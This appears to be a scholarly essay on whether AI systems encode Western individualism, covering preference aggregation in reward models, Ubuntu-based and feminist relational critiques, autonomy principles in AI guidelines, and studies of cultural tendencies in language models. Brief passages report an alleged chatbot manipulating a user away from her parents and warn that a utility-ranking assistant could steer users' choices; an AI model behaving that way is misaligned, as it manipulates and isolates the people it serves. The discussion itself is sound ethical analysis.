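| Raters | Prefer A (decide for yourself) | Prefer B (decide together) |
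|---|---|---|
| Larger group (70) | 63 | 7 |
| Smaller group (30) | 6 | 24 |
| Everyone (100) | 69 | 31 |

The single score that best fits all the raters puts A ahead by 0.80, the natural logarithm of 69/31. If the developer fitted each group separately, A would lead by 2.20 in the larger group and B would lead by 1.39 in the smaller one, a preference that the pooled score does not show.

The next step magnifies the majority's lead. A developer who chose the higher-scoring answer would give everyone A. In practice, developers usually penalise the language model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. If the strength of that penalty is k, the model does best by multiplying its earlier odds of giving A instead of B by e^(0.80/k). If it used to give the two answers equally often and k is 0.2, the new odds are e^4, or about 55 to 1. It then gives A about 98 per cent of the time, even though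 nearly a third of the raters preferred B.

The Boltzmann assumption helps to explain this. The fitted model is the one that would result if all 100 raters slightly preferred A and 31 of them had chosen the other option by mistake. The model therefore cannot distinguish a population that mildly favours individual choice from two communities that firmly disagree.

The formula does not itself favour individualism. If the groups swapped sizes, the model would give B about 86 per cent of the time, even to people who had good reason to keep their parents out of the decision. Even with 50 raters from each group, A would win 55 votes to 45, because the group that favours it is more united, and the model would give A about 73 per cent of the time.

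Real systems have more room for manoeuvre than this example. A model can pick up clues about the user from the conversation, and a third answer that begins by asking how she gets on with her parents might please both groups. But a developer who fits one score has no way of seeing that such an answer is needed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that developers typically combine preferences in this way and so overlook how deeply people's values conflict. (Some newer methods keep the raters' views separate.)

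### Rationality as the mark of a person

Sabelo Mhlambi argues that Western thinkers traditionally held that rationality makes someone a person, and that their societies then denied full personhood to many people on the ground that they lacked it. In the BU Today interview *Can an Ancient African Philosophy Save Us from AI Bias?*, Mhlambi says the idea of the "rational European" was used to deny that Africans and indigenous people were rational too, and so to justify subjugating them. Americans proclaimed liberty while keeping slaves, and European free markets depended on markets that colonisers imposed by force.

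On this account, these exclusions shaped economies, governments and racial hierarchies, which in turn shaped the data that AI systems learn from. Mhlambi cites systems that wrongly rate African Americans as more likely than white people to reoffend, because they learned from biased judges, and systems that score the résumés of women and Black applicants lower. People see machines as rational, which makes it harder to notice that these systems are copying old discrimination.

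In Ubuntu, people become persons through their relationships with others, so a system that damages those relationships does something worse than make inaccurate predictions. According to Connor Wright's summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Mhlambi's version of Ubuntu rests on social progress, social harmony and human dignity. Predictive policing violates it by reducing people to data points and treating them as separate from their community.

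The history seriously discredits how Europeans used the idea of rationality, but it does not show that the idea is wrong. Mhlambi acknowledges that the people Europeans called irrational were in fact rational, so one can condemn the lie and still think that reason is what makes someone a person. The sentencing example also has a simpler explanation, since biased records will produce biased predictions whatever the programmers believe about personhood. Finally, "rationality" here means a capacity for reason that supposedly sets human beings apart. In decision theory it means consistency among preferences, so an argument against the first idea does not automatically count against the second.

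The relational view has more to add when the predictions are accurate. Suppose a system correctly calculates that a man is likely to reoffend because he has no job and his brother is in prison. Judged on accuracy alone, the system has no fault. But a follower of Mhlambi could object that a court that gives him a longer sentence for this reason is holding his family against him, and will probably weaken the ties that might have kept him out of trouble. This partly answers the University of Cape Town's complaint that writers on AI often assert Ubuntu's values without showing how they change the analysis.

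A relational standard of personhood can exclude people too. In Wright's summary, personhood is a state that people can lose and regain, and someone who harms the community is no longer a person in this sense, though still one biologically. A community could use that standard against a convict or a dissenter, much as Europeans used the standard of rationality against Africans. Mhlambi's commitment to human dignity presumably guards against this, but then it is dignity that protects the outcast, since the relationships have already broken down. (Mhlambi and a co-author later carried the relational argument over to the principle of autonomy, in *Decolonizing AI Ethics* (2023).)

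### Birhane's critique of the detached observer

Abeba Birhane, then a researcher at University College Dublin, is more concerned with knowledge than with choice. *Algorithmic injustice* (Birhane, 2021) describes a "dominant orthodoxy" in Western thought, which holds that the knower stands apart from the world and uses reason to find truths that apply in any context. She traces it from Plato to Descartes, who wanted to rebuild knowledge on reason alone, and to Newton, whose physics encouraged people to see the world as a collection of separate atoms. She also includes Thomas Bayes, whose theorem is a rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence. She argues that data scientists inherit this outlook when they treat a dataset as a neutral picture of the world, even though somebody decided what to measure and stripped out much of the context.

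She proposes instead that people come to know things through involvement with one another. She draws on ubuntu, on the Black feminist Patricia Hill Collins's distinction between book learning and the wisdom that comes from experience, and on enactive cognitive science, which holds that people make sense of the world by engaging with it. On this view, developers should start with the people a system is most likely to harm, because they are best placed to recognise the harm. Developers should also try to understand why a pattern exists before using it to make predictions, and remember that sorting people into categories changes how those people live.

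Birhane thinks that treating bias as a flaw in the data misses much of the problem. She cites a study that found pedestrian detection systems made more errors with dark-skinned people. A developer could respond by adding more photographs of dark-skinned pedestrians. Birhane would also ask what the detector is for, since a system that recognises everyone equally well can still help someone monitor and punish them.

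All this is compatible with expected utility. A designer could reject Descartes, spend a year among the people a system will affect, and then build a machine that maximises expected utility using what they taught her. Birhane's criticism does apply to what a modeller knows, as her discussion of Bayes shows. She objects that Bayesian models can amplify stereotypes, and quotes the writer John Horgan's warning that evidence will merely confirm existing beliefs unless people look hard for other explanations. Suppose the police think a district is full of crime, patrol it more heavily and therefore record more crime there. A model that ignores the extra patrols will strengthen their belief, while one that allows for them need not. Bayes' theorem is correct in both cases. The result depends on whether the modeller knows about the patrols, and the people who live in the district probably do.

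In *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem*, Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone (2026) trace a similar history but reach a different conclusion. They find the roots of much AI governance vocabulary in Descartes, Enlightenment individualism and later social science, and contrast these with Ubuntu, Buddhist psychology and Confucian ethics. They object to officials applying the Western assumptions to machines, for instance by treating an AI agent's record as evidence of its character, but do not dispute the value of those assumptions for understanding human beings.

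In *Against Relationality*, St Johns replies to Birhane that the relational critique is itself substantially Western. The German philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey developed the concept of lived experience, which he thought should complement scientific explanation, and the sociologist Max Weber and many later thinkers adopted it. The concept is not tied to one political position, since Ernst Jünger, an opponent of liberal democracy, wrote a book about war as an inner experience. St Johns adds that African communal traditions have their own hierarchies, including patriarchal ones.

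St Johns is right about the sources, but Birhane had not hidden them. She names the Russian philosopher Mikhail Bakhtin and several Western cognitive scientists among her influences, says that her selection reflects her own training, and describes the boundary between rational and relational thought as fuzzy. *Analytic Relationality and the Relational Ethics of the Global South*, a defence of her work, also acknowledges that she draws on Western rationality, and proposes using analytic philosophy to define terms such as "harm" and "responsibility". The objection therefore does not refute her ethics, though it does weaken the simple view that reason is Western and relational thought is not. And if relational ethics is not discredited by having Western origins, neither is utility theory.

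St Johns's defence of statistics has more practical force. Without statistics, nobody could show that Black women face the highest rate of pregnancy complications. Birhane does not reject statistics altogether, and some of her own evidence, such as the error rates for pedestrians, depends on them. But her preference for understanding over prediction could do harm when a good prediction is available before an explanation. For example, a hospital that can predict which patients are about to deteriorate should act on the prediction even if it doesn't yet know the cause.

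### African reasons against maximising utility

Thaddeus Metz, whose account of Ubuntu appeared earlier, argues specifically against utilitarianism in *African Reasons Why AI Should Not Maximize Utility*, a chapter of Okyere-Manu's collection *African Values, Ethics, and Technology* (2021). Utilitarianism holds that the right action is the one expected to produce the most well-being overall, counting everyone's equally. According to Metz, it is the dominant view of how to program automated systems, partly because it seems easy to put into numbers.

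Metz first appeals to human dignity. In his example, a self-driving car carrying two critically injured passengers can reach the hospital in time only by running over a pedestrian. A car programmed on utilitarian principles would do it, but respect for the pedestrian's dignity forbids it. Metz also defends the rights of whole peoples. If foreign powers enslaved a small African people to mine minerals, and enough people abroad prospered as a result, a weapon programmed on utilitarian principles would fight for the enslavers.

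His other two objections concern people close to us. Many African ethicists hold that family comes first, so a household robot should by default save its owner's mother before a visitor. A utilitarian robot might choose the visitor, particularly if the mother is old and sick. Utilitarianism also forbids some kinds of self-sacrifice. A parent might want a care robot to rescue their sickly child from a fire first, even if the parent's own survival would do more good overall. Metz thinks the parent is entitled to make that choice.

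These are objections to utilitarianism, and most of them don't apply to maximising expected utility. A designer can make the robot count the mother's life three times as heavily as the visitor's, or let the parent put a low weight on his or her own survival. A weapon's designer can give a people's freedom from domination a large value of its own. In each case the machine will still maximise expected utility, but it will no longer be utilitarian.

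Dignity is harder to accommodate. Suppose the car's designer counts each life as 1 and adds a penalty of 5 for killing someone deliberately. Running over the pedestrian to save two dying passengers now loses 6 and gains 2, so the car does not do it. With ten dying passengers, the gain would be 10 and the loss still 6, so the car would run the pedestrian over. A larger finite penalty only raises the number of passengers needed to outweigh it. An infinite penalty would break the continuity axiom and stop the car from driving at all, since every journey carries some slight risk of killing a person. The designer could instead rule out deliberate killing from the start and let the car maximise utility among the remaining options, but this means accepting that some moral rules are not quantities to trade against others. Metz may not need an absolute rule, because he says only that a human right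 should hold when violating it would produce "marginally" more value.

Metz says majorities can be wrong, as nineteenth-century Americans were about slavery, so he does not think majority support makes values right for a society. He uses African thought because a long-lived tradition probably has something to teach outsiders, and he expects many of them to agree with him. He credits the general point about self-sacrifice to the American philosophers Robert Nozick and Michael Slote, and he also takes from Nozick the example of a sheriff who frames an innocent person to calm a mob. He adds that followers of Kant would accept the points about dignity and self-sacrifice, though perhaps not those about group rights and family. The chapter is therefore better evidence that utilitarianism is a poor guide for machines everywhere than that utilitarianism fits only the West.

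Metz describes the traditional belief that a divine energy, which he calls vital force, gives human beings their dignity, but he means his argument to work whatever the source of dignity is. That breadth may be a drawback for someone who believes in vital force, because an ethics that works equally well without it may leave out what, for them, makes the ethics true. Flikschuh (2025), in *How not to ground an African moral theory*, criticises Metz's wider refusal to base ethics on metaphysics. She argues that he relies on metaphysical claims of his own, and asks whether he is rejecting only the African ones.

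### One ranking for each agent

The axioms apply most naturally to a single mind, and this is a real limit on how well they fit decisions that people make together. Suppose the young woman's family decides by majority vote. Each member has a perfectly consistent ranking:

| | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | Shop | Course | Job |
| Father | Course | Job | Shop |
| Daughter | Job | Shop | Course |

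The family prefers the shop to the course, the course to the job, and the job to the shop, each by two votes to one. Its majority preferences are therefore circular, although no member's own ranking is. To treat the family as one rational agent, a designer needs some other rule for combining the three rankings into one. Any such rule involves a judgement about whose wishes should count and for how much, which the axioms cannot supply.

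Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from their reasons and values, often while deciding. The woman may not know what she wants until she has talked to her parents, and what they say may change what she cares about. If she ranks her options for a system alone, before that conversation, the system may record an answer she would not stand by a week later. The relational critics' case against the standard method is strongest here. Utility theory can represent her preferences after the conversation, but a developer who treats them as fixed inputs leaves out the process that produced them.

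The completeness axiom is the most doubtful of the four. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They may be unable to say which is better, which is different from finding them equally good. If the woman found the job and the shop equally good, a small housing allowance would make her prefer the job. If she still can't choose, she has no ranking of the two. Experiments have found that people do have such gaps in their preferences.

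Defenders of completeness reply that the gaps in her preferences leave her open to exploitation. She starts with the job plus the allowance and agrees to swap it for the shop, since she doesn't think the shop is worse. She then agrees to swap the shop for the job without the allowance, since she doesn't think that is worse than the shop. She has now lost the allowance and gained nothing. But Elliott Thornley showed that she can avoid exploitation by never accepting anything worse than an option she has already turned down. She would then refuse the second swap, without ever having to rank the job against the shop. On this evidence, a rational agent doesn't need complete preferences, and so doesn't need to maximise expected utility.

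This criticism doesn't depend on culture. Philosophers in Europe and America have long argued that some values can't be compared, and an engineer in Boston can be as torn between freedom and security as anyone else. To show that the axiom fits people in the Global Majority worse, a critic would need evidence that they have more of these gaps, or have them over more important matters. People with heavy family obligations may plausibly do so, but none of these arguments establishes it.

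A machine that ranks everything may also push people towards the options it ranks highest. If an assistant scores the job above the shop, it has an incentive to steer the woman towards the capital before she has made up her mind. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn about systems that influence people's career choices in this way. One remedy they explore is a machine that ranks outcomes within each task but not across tasks, so that it has no incentive to manipulate users into asking for things that are easier to deliver. In 2024 they did not know how to build such preferences at scale.

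More broadly, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should follow the standards appropriate to its role, such as those of a good assistant, instead of targeting preferences, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. A good adviser would ask the woman about her parents and her plans rather than simply give the answer that most raters liked. This proposal comes close to what relational critics want, though its arguments come mainly from decision theory and Western philosophy. People in Lagos and Boston may still disagree about what a good adviser would tell her, and developers would then have to choose between merging those views into one standard and building assistants that follow different ones.

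## Whose idea of autonomy do AI ethics principles protect?

AI ethics documents mostly protect individual autonomy, meaning each person's power to make their own decisions without coercion or deceit. Relational critics object that this leaves out the relationships through which people learn to make decisions and often make them. Some of these critics are Western feminists and others draw on Ubuntu, and they can disagree with one another about families. All these accounts would lead a designer to build much the same system when a person and their family want the same thing, but they differ when the person hands a decision to the family or disagrees with them.

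### What the documents protect

Autonomy is a common principle in AI ethics, though some others appear more often. In 2019 Anna Jobin and colleagues reviewed 84 sets of guidelines and found freedom or autonomy in 34, transparency in 73 and solidarity in six. They also found that people who agree on the name of a principle often disagree about what it means and how to apply it. *The role of the African value of Ubuntu in global AI inclusion* uses this finding to argue that context matters, especially in countries with a history of imposed values.

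The European Union's expert group wanted people to keep their self-determination. It received more than 500 comments on its first draft, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). In the final text, which PANELFIT quotes, the group wrote that AI systems should "support human autonomy and decision-making". This account treats autonomy as belonging to the individual user, and the threats to it are coercion, deception and machines that take over. A relative would matter only as a helper or as another source of pressure.

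The *Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) is more openly liberal. Its autonomy principle sets the goal of "increasing people's control over their lives and their surroundings". AI must allow individuals to pursue their own idea of a life worth living, and public institutions must not use it to promote or discredit any such idea. Under this last rule, a public hospital's software should not nudge a woman either to defer to her husband or to stop deferring to him.

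The Montréal Declaration covers relationships under a principle of solidarity, separate from autonomy, which requires health care systems that use AI to consider a patient's relationships with family and staff. The declaration also acknowledges that its principles reflect the culture of the society that produced them. But it does not rank those principles, so a hospital would have to decide for itself what to do when a patient's control and her family's role conflict.

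UNESCO's (2021) recommendation is harder to classify because it contains both an individual and a relational idea. One of its values is living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies. Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a member of the drafting group cited by Yilma (2025) in *Ethics of AI in Africa*, said the drafters added this passage to bring in Ubuntu and Eastern philosophies such as Buddhism and Taoism. Under the same heading, the recommendation opposes AI that undermines people's freedom and autonomous decision-making, as well as AI that turns individuals and groups against each other.

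Developers' own guidelines have a more direct effect, because companies use them in training. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic says it wants Claude to respect users' right to make decisions within their "own life and purview". If a legal activity endangers only the user, Claude should weigh the user's welfare against their autonomy and generally err on the side of autonomy. Under the constitution, users may rely on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection. In its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave, OpenAI also aims to leave users free to pursue their own goals. In October 2025 it added a section on respecting users' real-world ties, to stop its models from encouraging isolation or emotional dependence.

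Both companies therefore treat other people as a benefit to the user. But the idea of a user's own purview is least helpful for decisions that divide families. A mother's cancer treatment is clearly within her own purview, but her children may feel it is within theirs too.

*Fatal deception* explains why isolation matters to autonomy. People make decisions within a web of family and friends, and a chatbot that simulates connection without requiring effort or compromise can displace them. The article cites a lawsuit which alleges that ChatGPT told a 32-year-old woman that her parents "played roles in a story too small for your soul". If the allegation is true, this would be wrong under the individual account too, since that account already rules out manipulation. Under the relational account, there would also be reason to worry about a chatbot that never lied to her but was so agreeable that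 she stopped calling home.

### Individual and relational autonomy

Suppose an AI system recommends chemotherapy for a 62-year-old woman after cancer surgery. It estimates that the cancer will return within ten years in 24 of 100 patients like her without the treatment, and in 18 of 100 with it. The treatment would make her ill for months, and her daughter would have to stop working to look after her. Her husband and children expect to decide with her, as they have decided everything else.

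On the individual account, the system should present the recommendation to her. *Artificial autonomy and algorithmic paternalism* divides this account into autonomy as agency, which requires that she can make the decision and act on it, and autonomy as authenticity, which requires that the decision fits her own values. The American philosophers Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin explained authenticity by people's attitudes to their own desires. For example, a smoker who wishes he didn't crave cigarettes is acting on a desire he does not identify with. On this account, the system should therefore check that she understands the figures, ask what matters to her and treat her answer as final.

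Under this account, her family can take part, but only with her permission. She can even tell her doctors that her husband will decide, since delegating a decision is also a choice.

Relational autonomy began in Western feminist philosophy. From the late 1980s, Jennifer Nedelsky and others objected to the ideal of a self-sufficient man who owes nothing to anyone. They pointed out that people learn to reflect and to trust their own judgement from parents, teachers and friends, and that bad relationships can destroy these abilities. Most of them wanted to keep the concept of autonomy because it helped explain what was wrong with the oppression of women. Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar's collection *Relational Autonomy* (2000) established the term.

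Procedural versions of the theory judge a decision by how the person reached it. According to John Christman, a desire is someone's own if she would not feel alienated from it after reflecting on how she came to have it. If the patient looks back on a marriage in which her husband made the big decisions and is content with it, her wish to leave this one to him is autonomous, even if her oncologist finds it odd. A designer who accepted this view would give her time and make it easy for her to talk to people who help her think.

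Substantive theories of autonomy add requirements about what the patient wants or how she stands in relation to others. Marina Oshana argued that someone who lacks the power to refuse is not autonomous even if she is content, because people adapt their wishes to what they can get. Jon Elster's example is the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides he does not want them. If the patient says her husband should decide because her own opinion is worth nothing, a substantive theorist would not count this as an autonomous choice. The system should then arrange for someone to see her alone, ask whether she is afraid of anyone and offer her an independent advocate.

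Defenders of the procedural view reply that the hospital would then be judging her values. A doctor who does not know her culture, or a model trained on data from other cultures, could easily mistake devotion for servility. But a procedural test can miss the women whom oppression has harmed most, because they have learned to approve of it. I expect a reasonable designer to worry about both mistakes.

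### Mhlambi and Tiribelli's argument

Sabelo Mhlambi, whose earlier paper set Ubuntu against the Western idea of the rational person, and Simona Tiribelli made the best-known case against the autonomy principle in 2023. It has five steps:

1. Many AI ethics frameworks rely on autonomy to prevent harm.
2. They understand it as rational self-determination, an idea from Western liberal philosophy.
3. This idea misses many ways in which people can lose their autonomy.
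4. It also misses a wider range of harms that are rooted in colonisation and fall mostly on people who are already marginalised.
5. AI ethics should therefore adopt a relational idea of autonomy, drawn from moral philosophy and Ubuntu.

Tiribelli explains the third step more fully in *Inequalities and artificial intelligence*. Oppression can shape both the options people have and the judgement they use to choose among them, so a careful decision may only rationalise an unjust situation. Tiribelli therefore thinks that it is not enough for a system to perform equally well for everyone, and that developers should use AI to find out why unfair differences arise and which relations of power sustain them.

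Suppose our patient lives four hours from the nearest cancer centre because a colonial government built hospitals only where its own officials lived. The system may be equally accurate for every ethnic group, and she may sign the same consent form as everyone else. If she then refuses chemotherapy because she can't afford the journey, the form will record her refusal as a free choice. So Mhlambi and Tiribelli have good reason to say that something is missing.

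A liberal could agree with them, though. Joseph Raz, an influential liberal philosopher, held that a person needs an adequate range of options to be autonomous, and the patient lacks one. The third step is therefore an objection to the thin idea of autonomy as consent and control, which is common in guidelines, but not to the best Western accounts. The second step is also truer of the autonomy principles than of whole documents, as the Montréal solidarity principle shows.

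The last step has a more serious difficulty, because its two sources can lead to opposite advice even though both are relational. A feminist who holds a substantive view of autonomy would want someone to see the patient alone, in case her family is pressing her. A follower of Ubuntu would be more inclined to bring the family into the room, because her relationships with them make her a person and help make her autonomy possible. A designer has to know whether to treat the family as a possible threat to her autonomy or as part of its basis before anyone has met them.

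Tiribelli (2026), in *Decolonizing AI Ethics and Governance*, extends the argument to Mapuche and Māori ideas of personhood and proposes "Two-Eyed Seeing", an Indigenous approach that combines Indigenous and Western knowledge. A hospital using this approach would still need a rule for cases where the two kinds of knowledge lead to different decisions.

In *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026) propose a more modest change, replacing "respect for autonomy" with "respect for persons", which they think covers both communal relations and individual choices. Respect for persons also applies to people who cannot reason well. If the patient had dementia, staff following a principle of autonomy would have little to consider except her earlier wishes, while respect for persons would still require them to talk to her and involve the people who know her. The idea is also found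 outside Africa. The Belmont Report, which set out principles for medical research in the United States in 1979, used the same phrase and applied it to people with diminished autonomy.

### A Confucian account

The philosopher Ruiping Fan went further than most relational theorists in a 1997 paper, *Self-Determination vs. Family-Determination*, arguing that Western and East Asian medicine have different principles of autonomy with no common core. The Western principle gives the decision to the patient, assumes that what is good for her depends on her own wishes, and values independence. The East Asian principle gives the decision to the family, including the patient, assumes that some things are good for her whatever she wants, and values harmonious dependence.

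On this account, the system's recommendation should go to the family. The doctor might speak to the patient's husband or eldest child first, and the family would decide how to tell her. If she and her relatives disagreed, the doctor would normally wait for them to agree. This fits Amugongo and colleagues' description of Chinese communitarianism as putting social harmony and collective duty before individual autonomy.

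Fan's principle reflects only one reading of Confucianism. In the *Analects*, Confucius allows children to gently disagree with their parents, so harmony does not require them to stay silent. The principle also does not describe Chinese law today. The Civil Code that came into force in 2021 requires doctors to explain serious treatment to the patient and obtain her consent. They must turn to close relatives when explaining it to her is impossible or inappropriate. The word "inappropriate" leaves room for the older practice, but doctors must normally ask the patient first.

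### What each account would have a designer build

The table compares how the accounts would apply to the same patient. The Ubuntu row is an inference from the values of solidarity and dignity, and other followers of Ubuntu might fill it in differently.

| Account | Who receives the recommendation first | She says her husband should decide | She wants treatment and her family refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
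| Individual | The patient | Accept, if she is competent, informed and free from coercion | Treat her |
| Procedural relational | The patient, with anyone she wants present | Accept, if she still endorses this after time to reflect | Treat her, and help her find support |
| Substantive relational | The patient, alone | Accept only if she could safely refuse him and thinks her own view counts | Treat her, and check whether she is safe at home |
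| Ubuntu | The patient and her family together | Encourage them to discuss it together | Keep seeking agreement, but do not let the family override her dignity |
| Fan's Confucian account | The family, perhaps through one member | Accept, if the rest of the family agrees | Wait for agreement |

If she wants the treatment, understands it and has her family's support, every row leads to chemotherapy. The accounts also agree more than their supporters sometimes suggest about what the system should consider. *Beyond the Algorithm*, a paper on clinical care in Africa, points out that a recommendation can be medically correct and still ignore a patient's family obligations, religious commitments and ability to keep up the treatment. Even an oncologist who sees autonomy as wholly individual would want to know that the patient can't get to the hospital.

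But the accounts may weigh the same information differently. The daughter will lose her income if her mother has chemotherapy. On the individual account, this matters to the decision only if it matters to the patient. For a follower of Ubuntu, it matters anyway, because the decision also belongs to the daughter. The designer can't stay neutral, because a system that displayed only the patient's risk would leave out the daughter's loss, and one that displayed both might make a sick woman feel that she was a burden.

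### Families that do harm

The obvious objection to relational accounts is that families and communities can oppress their members. *Violence and Nonviolence* (2024), a conference paper on Ubuntu, argues that relational autonomy is supposed to protect people from abuse but can also enable it, because the relationships that support a person may be the ones that harm her. The University of Cape Town article cites Mensah and van Wynsberghe, who use African feminism to criticise patriarchal readings of Ubuntu. They note that the mines and electronic waste dumps that AI depends on often displace or harm women who farm and look after others. An appeal to communal harmony could hide that harm if men speak for the community.

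Supporters of relational autonomy can reply that they were the first to take this problem seriously. Feminists developed substantive theories because they saw women consenting to their own subordination. Amugongo and colleagues also say that the African communitarianism they defend recognises individual dignity as well as solidarity. This is a good answer for the feminist theories but less reassuring about Ubuntu, because somebody still has to decide when a family has violated that dignity. Fan's account offers the least to a woman whose relatives refuse to agree.

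An AI system might help the patient. *Human-machine relations and relational autonomy* (Kempt, Colombo and Nagel, 2024) argues that machines can belong to the network of relationships that supports a person's autonomy, by offering other perspectives and prompting reflection, but it warns against automating relationships themselves. The patient could ask a chatbot questions she would never ask in front of her husband. That could give her the confidence to speak, or it could replace a conversation she needed to have with her daughter. The outcome will depend partly on whether the company makes money from keeping her talking.

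### Does Ubuntu change what anyone would build?

The treatment case partly supports Anye Nyamnjoh's complaint, in the University of Cape Town article, that writers on AI invoke Ubuntu without changing the analysis. Telling the designer to promote solidarity changes nothing, since nobody had proposed a system that would undermine it. *The Ubuntu Way*, on health research, has a similar problem. It bases respect for research participants on their membership of a community, whereas Western ethics has emphasised their capacity to reason. The philosophical difference is real, but a researcher could obtain the same consent and avoid the same harms for either reason.

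More specific proposals, such as inviting the family by default or counting the daughter's lost income, do change the design. Nyamnjoh finds the clearest examples in data governance, where some authors want communities to run shared pools of data cooperatively instead of relying on each person's permission. If the system analyses the patient's genes, it also reveals information about her daughter and sisters, who have not consented. Some form of collective oversight would deal with this better than her consent alone. People can recognise this problem without Ubuntu, but Ubuntu gives a reason to treat the relatives' interest as central.

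Yilma doubts that Ubuntu is clear enough to guide developers. An engineer can't work out what to build from the saying that a person is a person through other persons. Yilma also finds confusion in official texts. In 2021 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights listed Ubuntu and a "communitarian ethos" as separate African values, although Ubuntu is communitarian. It also listed freedom from discrimination, which is not unique to Africa. South Africa mentioned Ubuntu in its interim constitution but left it out of the final one.

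Autonomy is vague as well. According to Tiribelli, the guidelines that Jobin and colleagues reviewed use the word for anything from human oversight of machines to the freedom to withdraw consent. But doctors and judges have spent decades making autonomy more precise through consent forms and tests of mental capacity. Ubuntu could become as precise in the same way, and in South Africa this has begun. The judges who relied on Ubuntu in the death penalty case were applying the interim constitution, and the country's courts have cited Ubuntu since. Yilma's objection is a strong argument against putting Ubuntu into a design manual today, but a weaker one against developing the concept.

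Yilma also asks whether African governments use Ubuntu in their AI policies. The study covers the strategies of Benin, Egypt, Ghana, Mauritius and Rwanda, the only ones available in English. None of them mentions Ubuntu. Yilma counts Benin's as an indirect exception because its key concepts include people, the planet, peace and solidarity. But people, planet, prosperity and peace, all on Benin's list, are also headings in the United Nations' 2030 development agenda, so Benin's strategy may not be an exception. Egypt's later charter interprets international guidelines and emphasizes that Egypt was the first Arab or African country to adhere to the principles of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. The African Union's 2024 strategy does name Ubuntu as a value that future guidelines should respect, but it doesn't explain how.

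This is good evidence against the claim that Ubuntu is the agreed position of a continent. It is much weaker evidence about how Africans make decisions, because government ministries and senior officials drafted most of the strategies with economic growth in mind, and five documents in English are a small sample from 55 countries. Most of the African professionals in the survey described earlier agreed that people must always consider their families, neighbours and colleagues, whether or not that idea appeared in their governments' strategies.

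### Autonomy without independence

Psychological evidence gives the autonomy principle its best defence. Self-determination theory, developed by the American psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, treats autonomy as a basic need of all people. But it defines autonomy as endorsing one's own actions, so its opposite is feeling controlled rather than depending on others. A patient who follows her husband's advice because she trusts him is autonomous in this sense, but one who obeys him to avoid an argument is not. Nor is one who refuses his advice only because she feels she ought to be independent.

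Valery Chirkov and colleagues tested the theory in 2003 with 559 people in South Korea, Russia, Turkey and the United States. They asked participants why they would follow various individualist and collectivist practices, with possible reasons ranging from outside pressure, through guilt and the wish for approval, to personal conviction. In all four countries, people whose reasons were closer to personal conviction reported greater well-being. Participants also personally endorsed practices that treat people as equals more readily than hierarchical ones, which suggests that a family that talks things over is easier to endorse than one in which the father decides.

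Later meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, support the same conclusion. Shi Yu, Chantal Levesque-Bristol and Yukiko Maeda (2018) found that autonomy and well-being were moderately correlated in both the United States and East Asia, with no reliable difference between the two. Gavin Slemp and colleagues (2018) combined 72 studies of managers' support for their employees' autonomy. Employees with more supportive managers reported greater well-being, and this relationship did not differ significantly between countries.

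An experiment by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper (1999) seems to contradict this. Children in San Francisco worked on puzzles that they had chosen themselves or that someone else had supposedly chosen for them. Anglo American children worked hardest on puzzles they had chosen, while Asian American children worked hardest when they believed their mothers had chosen. Defenders of self-determination theory can answer that these children endorsed their mothers' choice. If so, the experiment shows that autonomy does not always require making the choice oneself, as the theory predicts. But "endorsement" could become a label for whatever motivates people unless researchers measure it separately, as Chirkov's group did.

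The evidence is also limited because it consists largely of correlations between questionnaire answers, and happy people may take a kinder view of their own reasons. It cannot reveal the problem that worries substantive theorists, because a woman who has learned to approve of her subordination may report that she is content and believes in her reasons. Still, it counts heavily against the claim that autonomy matters only to Westerners. It gives less support to the wording of the documents, because "control over their lives", in the Montréal Declaration, sounds more like independence than endorsement. A designer who took the phrase literally might treat any involvement by relatives as interference.

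One practical answer is for the system, or preferably a nurse, to ask the patient privately at the start how she would like to decide and whom she wants involved. A follower of Fan would rightly object that this question already treats her as the one in charge, but wrongly asking her is a less serious mistake than wrongly going to her family first. A woman who wants her family to decide can say so and loses almost nothing by being asked, while a woman who wants to decide for herself may never find out that there was a decision to make if the hospital goes to her family first.

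## Do today's language models favour individual choice?

There is reasonable evidence that language models mostly favour individual choice when people ask them about marriage and family, and that models built in China seem to do so too. The further claim that they give Western advice to people whose societies want something else relies heavily on one audit, which used a faulty measure. Models' recommendations also vary with the topic, the country a user mentions and, less predictably, the language of the question.

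### The dispute over language

If models pick up an outlook from text, they might pick up a different one from Chinese than from English. *Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (Lu, Song and Zhang, 2025) tested this idea on OpenAI's GPT-4 and on ERNIE 3.5, from the Chinese company Baidu, using tests that psychologists use on people. The researchers ran each test 100 times in each language, according to *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently* (Dolan, 2026).

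In Chinese, both models gave more interdependent and holistic answers. They chose pairs of circles with greater overlap to represent a person and their relatives or colleagues. They attributed people's behaviour more to the situation and less to personality. They were also more likely to reject a logically valid argument with an implausible conclusion (everything made of plants is healthy, cigarettes are made of plants, so cigarettes are healthy). The reported effects were medium to large. In an example from MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn't culturally neutral, research finds*, GPT chose between two slogans for an insurance company. It leaned towards the one about "your future" in English and the one about "your family's future" in Chinese.

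Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs*, repeated the work with four American and four Chinese models and found almost no effect of language. In their first experiment, the average scores in the two languages differed by 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. A few models' scores did change with language in particular tasks, but not in the same direction. When the models explained people's behaviour, Qwen's ratings were about half a standard deviation higher in Chinese, while GPT's and ERNIE's were slightly lower.

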